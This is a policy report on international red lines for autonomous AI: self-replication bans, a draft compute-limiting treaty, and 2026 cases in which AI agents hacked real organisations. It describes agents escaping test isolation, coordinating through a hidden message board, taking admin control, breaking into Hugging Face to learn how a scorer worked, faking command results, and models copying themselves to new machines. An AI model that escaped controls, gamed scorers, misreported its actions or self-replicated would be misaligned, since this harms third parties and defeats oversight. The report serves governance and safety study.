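*A cloud service restarts copies of an agent.* A company runs a customer-service agent on rented servers. An engineer has set the hosting software to add copies when traffic rises and replace any that crash, with a limit of 500. One night, while everyone is asleep, the software starts 40 copies. The Beijing statement requires human assistance as well as approval, so a strict reader could find a violation in the normal operation of any large AI service. The company's best defence is that the agent did not copy "itself", because the hosting software made the copies. That defence fails if the agent manages the hosting software, as agents increasingly do.

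Under the Call's wording, the engineer's standing order could count as authorisation, but so could a vague order to keep a job running no matter what. Under a better clause, a standing order would count only if it specified the model, the servers, the maximum number of copies and an end date. Any copy beyond that maximum would then be a violation, whether a person or an AI system started it.

At Anthropic, roughly speaking, Claude writes most of the code and people approve it, and some of that code presumably helps to train the next Claude. The Beijing statement's requirement of human approval and assistance covers the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability, so it applies here, and Anthropic complies as long as its engineers really do approve and assist. The Call's example may not apply, because a model that helps to build its successor is arguably not improving itself.

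The value of the approval is harder to judge. An engineer who approves 400 changes in an eight-hour day spends an average of 72 seconds on each. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on a workshop of 76 experts, calls such cursory approval "rubber-stamping" in its discussion of military AI and describes it as difficult to detect. Inspectors could ask for records of how long reviewers took and how often they rejected a change, but a developer could make reviews look slower in the records without making anyone read the code.

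Drafters could instead measure the result. OpenAI's safety framework sets its critical level for self-improvement at a superhuman research agent, or at a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), sustained for several months. The Call's organisers have suggested starting from such company definitions. But if confirming that speed took three months, about three generations would appear in the meantime, so a ban based on measured speed alone would come very late.

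If tests show that a model can break into a server and install a copy of itself, but its developer keeps it on isolated machines and it has never tried to leave, the model has not breached a ban on replicating. Whether it breaches a ban on being able to replicate depends on what "able" means.

If "able" refers to the model's skill, any model that knows how to copy itself is illegal, including some already in circulation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that models could already set up cloud servers, write self-spreading code and get their own weights out through simple security. In the Palisade experiment of 2026, openly available Qwen models copied themselves to new machines. States would have to exempt such models or order a recall that nobody could carry out. If "able" refers to the whole installation, including its security controls, the model is legal until someone steals the weights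 or connects the machine to the internet. The Beijing wording fits this reading better, because a system that needs a person's key for every copy is not able to copy itself without approval. Inspectors would then have to examine the developer's security as well as its model.

*A third party adds tools to an openly released model.* A developer publishes the weights of a model that refuses to copy itself. Someone in another country trains it to stop refusing and adds a command line and planning software, and the resulting agent copies itself to rented servers. A ban on conduct would make that person responsible, though investigators might not be able to find them. A ban on capability would apply to the developer only if the official test used equally good tools, and the Fudan team's results suggest that planning software can determine whether a model manages to replicate.

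The developer could satisfy a ban on release only by showing that nobody could equip the model for replication, which is probably impossible for a capable model. Open release also conflicts with the termination principle, because no one can switch off every downloaded copy. Read strictly, the ban and the principle would each end the open release of the most capable models. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, still signed the Call. Its GLM-5.2 was one of the models that completed every step of replication in Zhou and Freeman's tests.

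### The argument for red lines

Supporters of red lines start from the premise that some outcomes are unacceptable to everyone. No government wants an AI system that nobody can stop, so even rivals could at least agree to ban such systems. Workshop organisers report that the same six areas of risk, including loss of control and offensive cyber capabilities, came up independently in every workshop. That is some evidence of agreement, though people who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to favour them. Agreeing that an outcome is bad is also easier than giving up the steps that might lead to it. The Future Society expects governments and companies to seek exemptions by citing national security and claiming that superficial human oversight is enough, but such exemptions would defeat the purpose of a red line.

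The next premise is that experts can define the lines before anyone crosses them. This is plausible for unauthorised copying, where drafting can resolve most of the hard cases above. It is much less plausible for self-improvement, because companies already use AI to improve AI and any limit would fall somewhere along a continuous process. A forecasting researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues also argued that the more concrete a line is, the further it is from the danger it is supposed to prevent. For example, a limit on a benchmark score is easy to check, but a developer could stay below it while its research accelerated.

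Supporters also argue that a narrow ban would burden developers little because they could go on building everything else. This is largely true of a ban on conduct, as almost no legitimate business depends on software that copies itself without permission. But if the explainer is right that today's developers probably cannot prove compliance, a ban on release would keep most current language models off the market until someone invented a better way to build them. The explainer accepts this, arguing that the required level of safety should depend on what people need and not on what developers can achieve. That position is coherent, but it is inconsistent with the claim that the ban would be narrow and place little burden on developers.

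The downsides of a prohibition also depend on its timing. OpenAI hesitated to publish GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse, and the organisers concede that banning the next generation of models would probably have been a mistake.

The organisers cite arms control treaties as evidence that rivals can agree. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The organisers also cite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975, a less encouraging example because it had no means of verification and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. When a critic raised these problems, an organiser replied that they were why the Call demands verification and enforcement.

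### Objections and the organisers' replies

The most common complaint is that the lines are vague. One critic of the Call observed that a ban on AI systems that threaten many people's jobs would have the same form as the published examples, and would be just as unclear about when it had been broken. Models improve steadily on replication tests, with no obvious point at which a regulator should step in. The researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues disagreed about red lines for automated AI research, and even supporters saw problems with implementing them. Five clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample was small and not random, but it included researchers who would have to work under such rules.

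The organisers reply that a threshold can be arbitrary and still useful. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants set a maximum probability of catastrophe, and the principle would be just as sound if that maximum were ten times higher or lower. A treaty could state the prohibition and leave the measurements to a technical body, which would update them as the science changed. CeSIA's research agenda therefore includes merging the companies' thresholds into a common minimum, drafting treaty language, improving estimates of risk, and planning what states should do when a system crosses a red line.

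The reply is sound but limited, because aviation regulators can check their estimates against millions of flights, and there is no comparable record for AI systems escaping control. Leaving the details until later also carries a political risk. The organisers kept the text broad to win signatures, and left out the word "extinction" because most heads of state and organisations would have refused to sign. Some of that support may disappear once there are specific red lines to debate.

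Other critics think the lists focus on the wrong danger. If the real danger is a system far more capable than people in nearly everything, it could cause a disaster in ways no list anticipates, and rules against copying or hacking might not restrain it. The organisers answer that the line on self-improvement is meant to stop developers before they build such a system. This works only if self-improvement is the main way to build one. A company could also do so with human researchers and more computing power, or with AI researchers whose work people approve without reading. Critics who find the organisers' answer too weak prefer to limit general ability directly, by capping scores on long real-world tasks or the computing power used in training.

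Another problem is that the same skill can be useful and dangerous. The World Economic Forum's rule on breaking into computers separates defenders from attackers according to whether the system had permission. The Call's example is similar. It prohibits the "uncontrolled release" of offensive agents, but would let a developer supply them to vetted defenders. This approach preserves the useful work, but permission is not a property of the model, so the rule ends up governing who has access. Even an agent working for a fully authorised user can violate it by breaking out of a test or mistaking a real company for a simulated one.

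## Limits on computing power and research: the draft superintelligence treaty

Some proposals would limit what developers put into an AI system instead of what the system can do. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and a government can count chips before anyone uses them to build something dangerous. A capability test requires a trained model, and by then someone could copy or steal the weights. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would prefer to limit capabilities, but that nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it. They therefore propose limiting computing power, or "compute", as a stand-in.

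Few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only one company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories produce the key processors, though he called this speculative. Large stocks of chips are also hard to hide because they use so much power. One H100, the Nvidia chip the draft uses as its unit of measurement, draws about as much as an average American home.

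The idea of capping compute predates the draft treaty. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on training above a set amount of compute. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first working compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

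Scher and his three co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents their draft treaty, published in November 2025, as one example of an agreement that could prevent this. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, and an accused state could not defend itself by arguing that its model was harmless.

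### The thresholds for training

The draft sets different limits for the initial training of a new model and for later training, which adjusts a model that already exists.

| Compute used in the run | Initial training | Later training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Prohibited |
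| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | Prohibited |

These limits are low. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 100 times the maximum, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded it by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The agreement would leave such models in use but stop anyone from training another at that scale. The separate limit on later training exists because governments cannot recall the large models already on the internet, but may still be able to prevent major changes to them.

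MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends the low limits by arguing that nobody knows how much compute it takes to reach dangerous abilities. The same uncertainty could support quite different limits. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which covers 166 experts, says it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them.

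A developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to report it beforehand, estimate its size and give supervised access to all the code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present and approve the run in writing, and the code could use only techniques on an approved list. Either country could therefore block a medium-sized run at a university in a third country. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology, and some of these runs could exceed 10^24 FLOP.

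### How long a run takes

A limit on FLOP is useful only if inspectors know how much hardware a prohibited run would need. A simple formula connects the two:

time = FLOP / (chips × speed × utilisation)

Speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose a developer plans a run of 10^24 FLOP on chips that perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, at 40% utilisation. Each chip completes 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the run needs 2.5 billion chip-seconds. A thousand chips would finish it in 29 days, while 16 chips would need about five years.

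Scher and colleagues make assumptions more favourable to a cheat. They suppose that the developer uses less precise arithmetic, which doubles the speed of an H100, and reaches 50% utilisation. Their appendix on locating chips gives these times, along with a timetable for registering clusters of each size:

| H100s | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
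| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The draft requires owners to register any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and to keep it in a declared facility. This rule makes the limit on training runs enforceable, because without it a developer could do a prohibited run in a warehouse that no inspector knew about. The limit on runs is still needed, since a developer could otherwise declare a data centre and train anything there. Under both rules, any cluster small enough to escape observation would take years to finish a prohibited run.

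The two limits fit together less well for later training. On the same assumptions, 16 chips reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days, so someone could make a prohibited modification to a downloaded model in that time without registering anything, though the small cluster's memory would restrict which models they could use. This gap matters for autonomy in particular, because developers now get much of their models' improvement after the initial training.

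Someone might also link ten small clusters and finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 73 days. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they share fast connections or work on the same job, but inspectors would still have to notice the link. The draft also bans research on training across many sites.

### Checking the chips

Article V gives states 120 days to find all clusters above the limit, move them into declared facilities and submit a register, which they must update every 90 days. The 120-day deadline conflicts with the appendix, which allows two years for the smallest clusters. The longer period is more realistic, since Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. Companies would still own their chips and could continue running existing models.

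Article VI extends monitoring to chip factories, so inspectors can follow each new chip until it is installed in a declared facility. Members could trade chips with each other but would normally not sell them to other states, which would give those states a reason to join.

Article VII covers monitoring what the chips are used for. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption or repeat part of a declared job to see whether they get the same result. They could also restrict the connections between groups of chips, because training requires the chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not tell what a facility was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off. Military and intelligence sites might get less intrusive inspections. This may be necessary to get governments to sign, but it would weaken checks where a state would be most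 likely to hide a secret project.

### Restrictions on research

AI also improves through better methods. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability has fallen about threefold a year. Finke (2026) agrees in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that capping compute would not by itself pause progress, even if the cap were below what developers commonly use.

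Article VIII therefore restricts work that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts ways to train models outside monitored facilities, advances in manufacturing AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient ones. A technical body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which states must monitor, and "prohibited" work, which they must prevent. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

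That boundary would be hard to draw. Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 as a method for machine translation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about sevenfold. Under the draft, its inventors could have claimed the exemption for specific applications, and a regulator might not have seen the wider use until after publication.

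Each state would need an agency to penalise forbidden research. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could monitor that many people, but about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and only a few of them might be needed to develop a new approach. Scher called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points, and added that counting researchers helps only while people, not AI systems, do most of the research.

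One precedent for such a ban is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in the private sector. The government dropped a test case in 1979, and courts have never settled whether this rule is constitutional, so an American law implementing Article VIII could face a long legal challenge.

### Governance, inspections and force

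An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Below the Council, a Coalition Technical Body led by a director-general would collect declarations, coordinate inspections and update the thresholds. In an emergency the director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The version that Scher presented in August 2025 relied more on a central agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and set the threshold for clusters at eight H100s. The later draft leaves much of the checking to the two powers' own intelligence services.

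Under Article X, any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision, up to 20 times a year. But the Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The host would also help choose the inspectors. These rules would work better against smaller states than against the two countries most likely to build superintelligence. Protection from retaliation and asylum abroad for whistleblowers, also in the draft, would partly compensate for this weakness.

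A state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Council could then order more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. The two founding members could use the same veto to block any of these measures against themselves.

Article XII goes much further than sanctions. A member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The draft calls these measures "Protective Actions" and reserves them for a last resort. The attacker would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, but it would not need the Council's permission, and the Council would review the action only afterwards. Members would promise not to retaliate, but a state outside the agreement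 would not, and an attack on its data centre could start a war. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent. They cite the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as precedents, but note that a precedent shows only that states can take such action, not that it works.

### Leaving and ending the agreement

The agreement would have no end date. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During those months it would have to remove or disable its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment under supervision, and it could still become a target of protective actions after withdrawing. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. It could keep 1,000 chips and use them to finish a run of 10^24 FLOP within a month.

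Finke recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal, based on the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far. If a state outside the agreement suddenly catches up, members need to be free to respond quickly. Finke also warns that states are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. A longer notice period, however, gives more protection to the members that stay.

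Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. They also mention expert consensus and strong controls on misuse, but leave the details open. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none with specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke instead proposes a fixed initial period in which a new organisation decides when development could safely resume. This would give states a date to plan around, though developers who expected the limits to expire could spend the time preparing for a race.

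### Is compute a good measure of the danger?

Compute is a poor measure of autonomy. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from an AI developer with an interest in the outcome, argues that capability depends on more than compute and that risk depends on more than capability. Removing an approval step can make an agent more autonomous without any training. The draft treaty would allow people to run the Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's experiment. A state worried about self-copying would need a ban on that conduct in addition to the draft's limits.

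Scher and colleagues reply that compute is easy to define and that the technical body could test models trained under the limits, then lower the thresholds if the models proved too capable. This is a reasonable defence of compute limits as a way to slow the arrival of more powerful models. The limits do much less to control the abilities that current models already have.

Developers also increasingly improve results by letting a model do more computation while it works on a problem. The draft limits training but mostly permits this. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the trend and say that their agreement would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon, but might not later. They concede that if a model could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people use it, which would require more invasive inspections.

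In August 2025 they thought existing models did not obviously have that ability. That judgement is much less secure now that Anthropic credits Claude with leading part of its AI research. A government could comply with every limit on new training while using existing models to look for better methods.

### The costs

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. Inspectors might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers to monitor researchers. The authors consider this less dangerous than letting a handful of people control a superintelligence. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and would make an exception only because progress would otherwise continue.

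Their case depends heavily on the probability of disaster. They write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, a risk that no other industry would accept. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most gave a lower figure. Even if the risk is 10%, the agreement would not eliminate it, because the agreement might fail, and enforcing it might cause a war. Someone who expects those dangers to be small will accept great sacrifices to prevent extinction, while someone who thinks extinction unlikely will see the agreement as decades of lost medical and scientific progress.

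The length of the halt is also disputed. If AI systems could do alignment research themselves, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because early systems might be untrustworthy or unable to solve the problem, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. They accept that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but want an agreement that could last for decades if necessary.

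### Political will and the staged route

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues do not expect governments to sign soon. They wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop, and repeated in the conference version (2026) that the political will "does not yet exist". An earlier version, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, carries the disclaimer "We are not policy experts".

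Appendix C of the 2025 paper describes a gradual route in six stages, as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems each year, and announce major training runs in advance.
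3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Members work on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. They develop superintelligence using the solutions they have found.

The two governments have agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, which resemble parts of the first two stages. These stages come before any cap on training and are useful even if the later ones never happen, because advance notice of a large training run could prevent a misunderstanding between rivals.

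But a gradual route also gives states time to prepare to evade the limits. Scher warned that a government expecting inspectors in a year might build a secret data centre before they arrived. More chips would spread in the meantime, and models would get better at doing AI research. By the time the two powers trusted each other enough to accept the limits, a cap on new training might no longer be enough.

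## What counts as a serious breach, tested on the cases of 2026

No treaty limits autonomous AI, so nobody could have breached one in 2026. But AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations that year, and these cases are a good test of what a treaty should count as a serious breach.

News reports use several words for such events almost interchangeably. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorisation, whether or not a rule forbade it. An accident is an incident that nobody at the responsible organisation intended. A violation breaks a rule, and it can happen without an incident, for example when a developer fails to file a report. The same event can be both an accident and a violation, as when a driver falls asleep and runs a red light. Serious breaches are the gravest violations, those that call for an outside inquiry.

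### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, agents reached the internet from 8 July and later used login details they found exposed there to get into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets.

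Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took private data, including a 731 MB file from one user's account. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling a single server process to having administrative access across several groups of servers. They also altered a private code repository, though the change never reached a release, and misused systems or accounts belonging to customers of two other companies.

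Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems, which was part of a different attack, led its staff to the agents. On 20 July they found stolen Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. It had taken OpenAI nine days from the first intrusion to realise that its own agents were responsible.

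The warnings began in May, when agents in training started leaving each other notes in a shared store of software packages. By 26 May some had used the store to get onto the internet, and an internal team saw examples of both the notes and the internet access around then. Agents gained administrator control of the store on 26 June. A monitoring alert the next day led responders to the hacking tests, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the tests. On 4 July the store broke down under the agents' activity, and responders then discovered the takeover. OpenAI shut the store down, blocked the routes the agents had used and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board within about a day.

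Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its defence, the agents got out in July through a previously unknown flaw. The leaders responsible for incident response had also not grasped the significance of the agents' messages to each other, but this is a weak defence, because it means that people inside the company had seen the behaviour and the news had not reached those who could stop it.

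### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI itself investigated the intrusion and brought in advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study dangerous behaviour in AI models, to examine what the agents had done and why. The resulting report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

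The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them roughly 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board the agents used to communicate. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. During the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, and the investigators substantially revised their report.

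To check how complete the final set was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, so three people could not have read them all. The investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do much of the searching and summarising, and checked the results by hand where they could. The copies made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. The investigators found no case of the copies lying, but were not confident that they would have caught one.

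Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and some 700 had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, and agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in, although agents recognised in their reasoning that this was outside their assigned tasks.

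In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent faked results by appearing to run one command while running another. The fakes that the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the method, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Summarizing the findings, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, since they were trying to fool the scorer. Investigators would rely on the same records whether or not the agents meant to deceive people, so a treaty should require developers to keep logs where agents cannot reach them.

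OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the takeover of OpenAI's systems on 19 July. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights that would probably have let them edit or delete old messages, but OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July. The investigators could not query the internal research model behind about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, and they could not retrieve data directly from OpenAI's systems. The scope also excluded how well the safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, and the planned fixes.

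OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators state that, apart from the cuts they mention, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates air crashes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself thinks a full inquiry should go further, tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and checking whether the developer's fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. The six-day inquiry is good evidence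 of what the agents did, but it did not try to establish whether OpenAI had been negligent, which an inquiry into a serious breach would have to do.

### The Australian Medicare portal

An internal OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent had been asked to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the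 server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information.

Nobody noticed the Medicare breach for almost two months. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI reviewed billions of earlier agent runs, and its security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August. OpenAI waited until 10 September to inform Services Australia, which runs the portal, by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there found the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

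The email came 83 days after the intrusion. For about 54 of those days OpenAI apparently did not know what had happened, and for the other 29 it knew but did not tell the government. The Australian government then took another nine days to pass the news to its top level, a delay that a stricter law for developers would not have shortened.

A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear and that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the company. Kwon said OpenAI had held back because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without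 OpenAI's email. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data in at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and it has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents.

OpenAI was still searching for further cases, spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data going back to November 2025. Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitored models in training in real time, which had let it warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This faster warning suggests that most of the earlier 83-day delay was avoidable.

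On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations from a "rapid review" and accepted them all. One is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, including "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government kept the review's findings secret, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The full title of PM&C's *Terms of Reference* shows that the review concerned the government's own arrangements for such an incident, so it was no substitute for an inquiry into OpenAI.

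Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the Australian Federal Police had received no formal report of a crime and opened no criminal investigation. Albanese called the direct implications of the breach minor but said similar incidents elsewhere might be more serious.

### Anthropic's three organisations

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one, had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious package Mythos 5 had put on PyPI, a public library of code, ran on 15 systems.

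These models mistook the real systems for part of a simulation, whereas OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face realised that the attack was outside their tasks. Anthropic's cases are therefore better evidence of a badly built test than of a model knowingly exceeding its instructions, though the models still broke into real organisations' systems.

Anthropic also searched its records after the Hugging Face intrusion. According to KBC, Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that a review of hundreds of millions of transcripts found no breach of an Australian government website. Both companies found cases or ruled them out by searching records that outsiders do not have.

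### Which laws would have required a report?

The European Union and California already require developers to report certain incidents, and New York will from January 2027. Their rules differ in what triggers a report and how soon it is due.

| Rules | Events that trigger a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | A "serious incident": a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the other harms |
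| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident": death or injury from a loss of control or from tampering with or theft of weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly the same events as in California | 72 hours |

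Developers choose whether to sign the European code, but the duty to report comes from the Act. The deadlines generally start when a developer learns of the incident or of its model's part in it.

The California law would probably not have covered the Medicare breach. Nobody was hurt, and the law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. It probably would not have covered Anthropic's cases either.

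The Hugging Face case comes closer to qualifying as a serious breach because agents faked some of their own records. The California definition excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, not their developer. Officials would also have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and the agents' crude fakes are weak evidence of that.

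In Europe, the code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches fits the Hugging Face case well. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. OpenAI never intended to release the internal model behind most of the attack, so its duty to report might depend entirely on the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the activity. A treaty that copied this exclusion would have its largest gap in its coverage of developers' most experimental models.

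If the rules had applied and required a warning to Australia, OpenAI would have missed every deadline in the table by staying silent about Medicare for 29 days after discovery. The 54 days before discovery would not have counted, because the deadlines start at discovery. Such deadlines put no pressure on developers to look, so drafters would need to add a separate duty to search the records within a set time after each run.

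### Five criteria, and where they disagree

Five considerations bear on whether a breach is serious: how much harm it did, how large it was, whether the developer could have foreseen it, whether the developer hid it or was slow to report it, and whether it crossed a border. Here is a rough scoring of the three main cases.

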